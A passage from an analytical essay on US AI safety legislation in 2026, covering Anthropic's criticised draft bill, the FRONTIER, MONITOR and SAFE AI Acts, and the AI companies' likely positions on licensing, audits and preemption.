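- The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
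- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.
- Outside evaluators would register with the department and could take payment from the company they were checking, provided that the fee was the same whatever they found. If they found an imminent risk, they would have 72 hours to tell the department.
- Federal law would override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

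Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that because evaluators would need no licence, they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry." Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. He thought Anthropic's business interests had won out over its safety concerns.

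Anthropic had its own reason to want the limit on other agencies. In June 2026 the Trump administration had used export controls to force the company's Fable and Mythos models out of public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. A rule that only a court could suspend a model, and only at one department's request, would prevent a repeat. Such a rule would protect developers from arbitrary officials, which is valuable under a government that had acted in near-total secrecy, but it would also protect a developer whose model really was dangerous.

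Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had drafted the text after policymakers wanted to know how its published policy framework might look as a bill. He said the draft did not contain everything Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because newer ideas, such as those in Amodei's essay on slowing the pace of AI development, were hard to turn into policy. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that nobody circulates their ideal law, but argued that legislators treat a company's draft as its opening request, so Anthropic had signalled that it would settle for something weak. Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

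Much of the draft was consistent with what Anthropic had wanted for years. Clark had opposed licensing in 2023, and in 2024 the company had asked Wiener to remove most pre-harm enforcement from his bill. Preemption was awkward for Anthropic, which was funding a campaign against it at the time. Replacing some state laws with federal duties on the same subjects is different from overriding state laws with nothing in their place, as the House had tried to do in 2025. But if the federal duties were weaker, the states would still have lost protections they had already enacted.

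The draft therefore supports the charge that the industry is weakening the rules that apply to it, which is the kind of capture Wei and colleagues found most experts worried about. It gives little support to Sacks's version, because an incumbent that wanted to use regulation against its rivals would be unlikely to make the outside checks so easy to pass.

### The federal bills of late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the companies were again asking for regulation in general terms. On 23 September, technology chief executives urged the United Nations to act on AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Ten days earlier, Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, had written in a post that he was "glad that the biggest AI companies are clamoring for regulation" (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). He wanted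 a law to require independent monitoring of all companies.

Safety advocates were more wary than many of them had been in 2023. On 16 September, at least 18 groups, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. They welcomed the companies' voluntary steps but did not cite those steps as a reason to pass a law.

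By then Congress had several AI bills before it. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act followed in July. It was meant to set a uniform national standard for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, with duties that varied with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

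OpenAI supported parts of that bill. Lehane endorsed the audit requirement at a meeting with legislators in September, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the company's first support for a federal mandate of that kind. This endorsement is the best evidence from these two years that OpenAI still held part of its 2023 position, because independent audits were the third of Altman's proposals to Kennedy. But the commitment was modest, because OpenAI already faced compulsory audits in Illinois from 2028 and remained free to oppose the rest of the federal bill.

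Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two more demanding bills have joined it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared all three on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main requirements | Known company positions by 4 December 2026 |
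|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | National standards for transparency, audits and incident reports | OpenAI supported parts, including audits |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluation by independent organisations; no binding federal safety standards | None |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a developer releases an advanced model; evaluation by independent organisations | None |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; models must meet federal standards before internal or external use | None |

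The last column is blank for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI's owner, SpaceX, but the blanks don't yet count against any of these companies. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act only on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service, and the SAFE AI Act is still a draft. Its sponsors, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November, when Beyer said they were still seeking comments on the text. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) does not name any company as a supporter.

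OpenAI will probably find the SAFE AI Act the hardest of the three to accept. The bill would make developers liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed other people, which is close to the opposite of the protection OpenAI supported in Illinois. The bill also tests Anthropic. In October Cimino said that Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to write into law. The SAFE AI Act now includes a pacing provision, which would let the federal testing centre hold companies to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Amodei can endorse that provision, propose better wording, or explain why he wanted restraint but not this law. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so a company that expects dangerous systems sooner could also fairly ask for an earlier start.

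The MONITOR Act is a more direct test for OpenAI than SB 1047 was, because it more closely resembles what Altman described to Kennedy, with a federal regulator, permission before release, and evaluators from outside both the company and the government. It would also remove OpenAI's main objection to SB 1047, that a state would be in charge. OpenAI cannot easily argue that the technology is still too weak to need a licence, because Altman and Brockman wrote "As we approach superintelligence" in a recent call for standards that Hashim and colleagues quote. The Act is also a test for Microsoft, which set out a detailed licensing scheme in 2023.

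Companies would also give up less by supporting the bill now than they would have in 2023. The Center for American Progress argues that the Trump administration's review of new models already amounts to licensing, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect put that arrangement into law. A company that already waits for officials before releasing a model would gain published rules and perhaps a way to appeal. But OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may dislike a permanent regulator that can delay a product.

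If OpenAI endorses the licence, or asks for amendments that keep it, the most favourable reading of Altman's testimony will look much more plausible than it has since May 2025. If OpenAI supports the audits but opposes approval before release, it will have kept his third proposal and given up his first. A company might also praise the bill's aims while working to replace it with a law that overrides the states and requires no approval. Advocates should be able to tell from the amendments a company requests whether it is doing this.
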